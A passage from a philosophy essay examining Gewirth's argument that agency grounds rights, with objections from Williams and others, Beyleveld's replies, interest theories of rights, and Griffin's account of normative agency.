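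Gewirth (1984), in *Rights and Virtues*, also criticises MacIntyre's own theory, which is based on virtues and traditions. He argues that the theory permits morally opposite outcomes, and that virtues must rest on human rights for their contents to be morally justified. But even if adding human rights would improve MacIntyre's theory, that doesn't show that every agent must claim them.

### Williams on making no rule at all

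In chapter 4 of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams (1985) discusses a simpler version of Gewirth's argument. He agrees that rational agents want a general freedom to pursue their purposes, and that if being a rational agent is enough to give one person a right, it is enough to give everyone the same right. He objects to the step in between, where the agent first claims a right.

Williams asks why an agent must lay down any rule for other people. If she were making rules, she certainly wouldn't allow others to interfere with her, but she might not be making rules at all. In a legal system, silence can amount to permission. If no law forbids parking in a street, for example, people may park there. But someone who isn't making laws doesn't permit anything by staying silent. Williams quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he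 when he strikes it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

This objection applies to line 8 of the proof. Someone like Stirner can accept that other people have no duty to leave him alone. If that is all "may" means, he can also accept that they may interfere and still be determined to have his freedom and fight anyone who tries to take it. He contradicts himself only if "may" means that he approves of their interfering, or at least doesn't mind, and he hasn't said that.

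Williams also considers what happens if two agents, A and B, each prescribe that others not interfere with them. A must agree that B is as rational in prescribing this as he is, but he may still have no reason to do what B prescribes, because one person's reasons for acting are not automatically reasons for anyone else. When A thinks about what B should do, he takes up B's point of view, as people do when they give advice beginning "if I were you". He might even conclude that B should interfere with him, just as each of the sailors could give the other good advice about how to win the plank.

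A follower of Kant might reply that a rational agent can step back from her own desires and see herself as one person among many. It then seems natural for her to look for rules that suit everyone. Williams thinks this reasoning works for questions of fact but not for decisions about what to do. When one sailor asks what he should think about the length of the plank, he is asking what anyone should think, because both sailors are trying to find out the truth about the same plank. When he asks what he should do, the decision is his, and he will act to satisfy desires he still has after stepping back from them.

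### Whether the replies succeed

Before Williams's book appeared, Gewirth had considered an amoralist who refuses to use words such as "ought" and "right" and therefore never reaches line 7. Gewirth's answer starts with a man who can save his life only by doing one particular thing, and so must accept that he ought to do it. Gewirth argues that the man must then also accept that he ought to be free to do it, and therefore that everyone else ought at least not to stop him. Since he needs this to remain an agent, he must regard their restraint as something they owe him, and therefore as something he has a right to.

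The doubtful step is from what an agent ought to be free to do to what other people ought to do. A captured soldier may consistently think that he ought to escape and that the guard ought to stop him. He needs the guard to let him go, but he doesn't think the guard has a duty to do so.

Gewirth would answer that "other people ought to refrain" is still a prudential judgement, based only on the soldier's own needs. That makes the step much easier to accept, because the soldier's needs do require the guard to keep out of his way. But then the third stage shows only that other people's needs require *me* to keep out of *their* way, which the driver can accept as a fact about pedestrians without accepting any duty. For the third stage to reach a moral conclusion, "ought" has to give a reason to the person whose conduct it concerns. The soldier can't establish that kind of "ought" just by pointing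 to what he needs, so the second stage seems to work only with the prudential meaning.

Beyleveld tries to answer Williams in *Williams' False Dilemma*, pointing out that Williams was discussing an argument suggested by Gewirth's, not Gewirth's own. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, a later restatement of Gewirth's argument for non-specialists, goes further and says that both MacIntyre and Williams misrepresented it. On Beyleveld's version, an agent *ought* to defend the conditions she needs for acting, unless she is willing to see her ability to act damaged. She claims a right to her freedom for this reason, rather than because she wants it.

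This helps answer one of Williams's objections. He asked why an agent who prescribes that others respect her freedom shouldn't also prescribe that they respect all her particular purposes, since she wants those to succeed just as much. Beyleveld can reply that the agent could give up any particular purpose but needs the general conditions of action whatever her purposes are.

*Williams' False Dilemma* also argues that an agent can't stay neutral about whether others may interfere with her against her will. Beyleveld lists four positions she might take: that interference is required, that it is permitted, that it is forbidden, or that it is neither permitted nor forbidden. He thinks she must hold that it is forbidden, because she has to oppose it and the other positions would leave her free not to. But a goalkeeper must oppose every shot to be keeping goal at all, and he still thinks the other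 team is entitled to shoot. Beyleveld could reply that the goalkeeper is using two standards, his own task and the rules of football, while the agent is using only one. But by the standard of the goalkeeper's task alone, scoring is "forbidden" only in the sense that a goal is the opposite of what he needs.

Another of Beyleveld's arguments concerns two agents, Albert and Brenda. Albert must hold that, because he is an agent, his will has final authority over what he does with his person. Brenda must hold the same about herself. Beyleveld concludes that, since they have the same reason, Albert must recognise Brenda's authority over herself and not interfere with her against her will. If this argument worked, it would establish the authority over one's own body that the Ontario court recognised in Mrs Malette's case, which the seven steps don't establish.

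But people can have the same reason without being bound to act for each other's sake. Parents have a reason to put their own children first, and a mother can see that her neighbour has the same reason without having to put the neighbour's child first. Likewise, Albert can agree that Brenda must treat her own will as final without treating it as final himself.

Beyleveld also supposes that Albert happens to treat other agents' necessary commitments as his own. Albert must then grant Brenda rights to the conditions of action. Beyleveld infers that Albert was already claiming such rights for himself, because Albert is only giving her needs the importance he gives his own. This doesn't follow. A man who loves his neighbour as himself will feed her when she is hungry because he cares about her, even if he never thought that she owed him food when he was hungry. The first part of Beyleveld's argument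 is still useful, because many people accept that they should give other people's basic needs the same importance as their own, and they can't consistently ignore what others need in order to act.

To derive a claim from an interest in Gewirth's way, a defender has to find a contradiction in someone who says, "I need my freedom and will fight for it, but nobody owes it to me." The defender can't do this by giving "must" or "ought" a stronger meaning than the agent accepted at the start. Stirner holds this position, and so far it looks consistent, though unpleasant.

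### Interests that are weighty enough

The *interest theory of rights* ties rights to interests and doesn't depend on showing that anyone has contradicted themselves. In *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, Bowen (2022) distinguishes two versions. On Joseph Raz's version, a being that can have rights has one if, other things being equal, some aspect of its well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. For example, Ann has a right that Beth not hit her if Ann's interest in not being hit is weighty enough to put Beth under a duty not to. On Matthew Kramer's version, Beth's duty only has to serve Ann's interests, even if something else justifies it.

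Only Raz's version could derive a duty from the stranger's interest. Kramer starts from a duty that already exists and asks who holds the corresponding right. Who holds the right still matters because, as Bowen explains, if Beth owes her duty to Ann, then Beth wrongs Ann by breaking it, and Ann has reason to resent her.

On a rival view, the *will theory*, to have a right is to have some control over another person's duty, such as the power to waive it. That makes it hard to see how babies could have any rights. The interest theory can include babies, but it also allows that a person might have a right she has no power to waive. So someone who relies on the interest theory needs a further argument to show that Mrs Malette could refuse blood.

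Whether an interest gives someone a claim on others depends on more than how great the interest is. Suppose the stranger will die unless somebody gives her a kidney. Her interest in staying alive is about as great as any interest can be, but most people don't think a passer-by has a duty to give her one of his. Her interest in keeping the five-pound note in her pocket is tiny, yet everyone has a duty not to steal it. This difference doesn't follow from the fact that she is an agent. To explain it, an interest theorist has to consider how much the duty would burden other people, and perhaps also whether taking something from her is worse than failing to give her something.

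This route requires the argument from agency to establish an interest large enough to matter. The argument is better at showing that nearly everyone has some interest in keeping both hands than at showing how great that interest is. But an interest theorist can also point out that breaking the stranger's hand would hurt her and frustrate her wants, both of which could help to justify a duty not to do it.

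If the stranger sincerely disowns her leg, then on Raz's version she has a right based on her interest in it only if she still has that interest. On Kramer's revised version, she could keep the right even if she herself would lose nothing, because the test is whether the duty typically benefits a human being. Bowen finds it unclear why the duty would then be owed to her in particular, since what typically benefits human beings has no more to do with her than with anyone else.

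### Griffin on protecting agency

James Griffin's *On Human Rights* (2008) starts closer to the argument from agency. He thinks human rights protect *normative agency*, roughly the capacity to form a view of a worthwhile life and to pursue it. For this, people must be able to choose for themselves, have at least minimal education and resources, and not be forcibly stopped by others.

Normative agency requires more than forming intentions, since a dog might intend to reach its bowl without any idea of a worthwhile life. Griffin can use the seven steps to help explain why his normative agents need health and liberty, but he has to show separately why their agency is valuable enough that others have a duty to protect it. He appeals to the high value people place on being able to shape their own lives. Zeke, who cares only about worshipping Baal, might not share that value, and he wouldn't contradict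 himself by rejecting it.

Griffin's view also leaves it unclear how much protection people get. Suppose a hospital takes a kidney from a healthy man without asking, and he is back at work a month later. He can still form and pursue a view of a good life, so it isn't obvious that the hospital has damaged his normative agency enough to violate a right. Griffin adds *practicalities*, facts about human nature and society that help to fix the boundaries of a right. For example, people are bad at judging when taking an organ would do no lasting harm, so a simple rule against taking organs without consent is safer. This is sensible, but it makes the right to bodily security depend on more than what an agent needs to act.

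*The Languages of Rights and of Human Rights* (2010) objects that Griffin gives human rights only to functioning human agents, and discusses people trapped in bodies that don't function. *Personhood versus Human Needs as Grounds for Human Rights* argues that Griffin relies on a narrowly liberal idea of agency. It proposes starting with activities that recur in different societies, and with what people need to take part in them at a minimally decent level. This resembles Doyal and Gough's approach, and it might suit a woman who doesn't think of her life as something to design. The choice between these views depends on whether a person's ability to shape her own life has special importance or is only one of several things that people need.

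### Counting people's interests without being asked

One could also start with the decision-maker instead of the person who has the interest. On this approach, anyone making a decision adverse to another person must consider that person's basic interests without being asked. A council that plans to close the only road to a farm must consider how the farmer will get to a doctor, even if she hasn't heard about the plan. A surgeon deciding whether to amputate an unconscious stranger's leg must consider her interest in keeping it.

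The argument from agency has to establish less under this rule than on the other routes. A decision-maker often knows only that the people affected are agents, and needs some idea of what they could lose. A list of interests that holds for nearly everyone is enough for this. If Zeke then tells the council that he never uses the road, the council can take him at his word without settling whether he still has an interest in being able to use it.

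The rule gives people a claim to consideration, which is weaker than a claim to get what they need. A judge sentencing a burglar has to count the burglar's liberty, but may still send him to prison. Lucas thought that justice itself shouldn't always override a society's other ideals. Still, this claim can make a practical difference. If three years in prison would protect the public just as well as five, a judge who counts the burglar's liberty has a reason to choose three.

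But a council could claim to have counted the farmer's access to a doctor and still have given it almost no weight. To prevent this, the rule would have to require decision-makers to give basic interests *proper* weight, which would take the same kind of argument about weight as the interest theory needs. It is also unclear what makes a decision adverse. The driver who decides to overtake on a blind bend puts the stranger at risk, so the rule plainly applies to him. But someone who sees her in the road and walks on leaves her no worse off than if he had stayed at home. If the rule applies only to people who make others worse off, he hasn't broken it.

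The rule also doesn't explain why a decision-maker must care about justice. Williams similarly thinks that asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own advantages may be a good test of justice for those who already care about it, but that it won't persuade anyone else. Most councils and judges profess to treat people justly, and it is fair to hold them to that, but the driver may never have professed this. To show that he too must count the stranger's interests, we would need to show that anyone who puts another person at risk owes that person a justification. He can deny this without denying that the stranger is an agent or that she has an interest in her leg.
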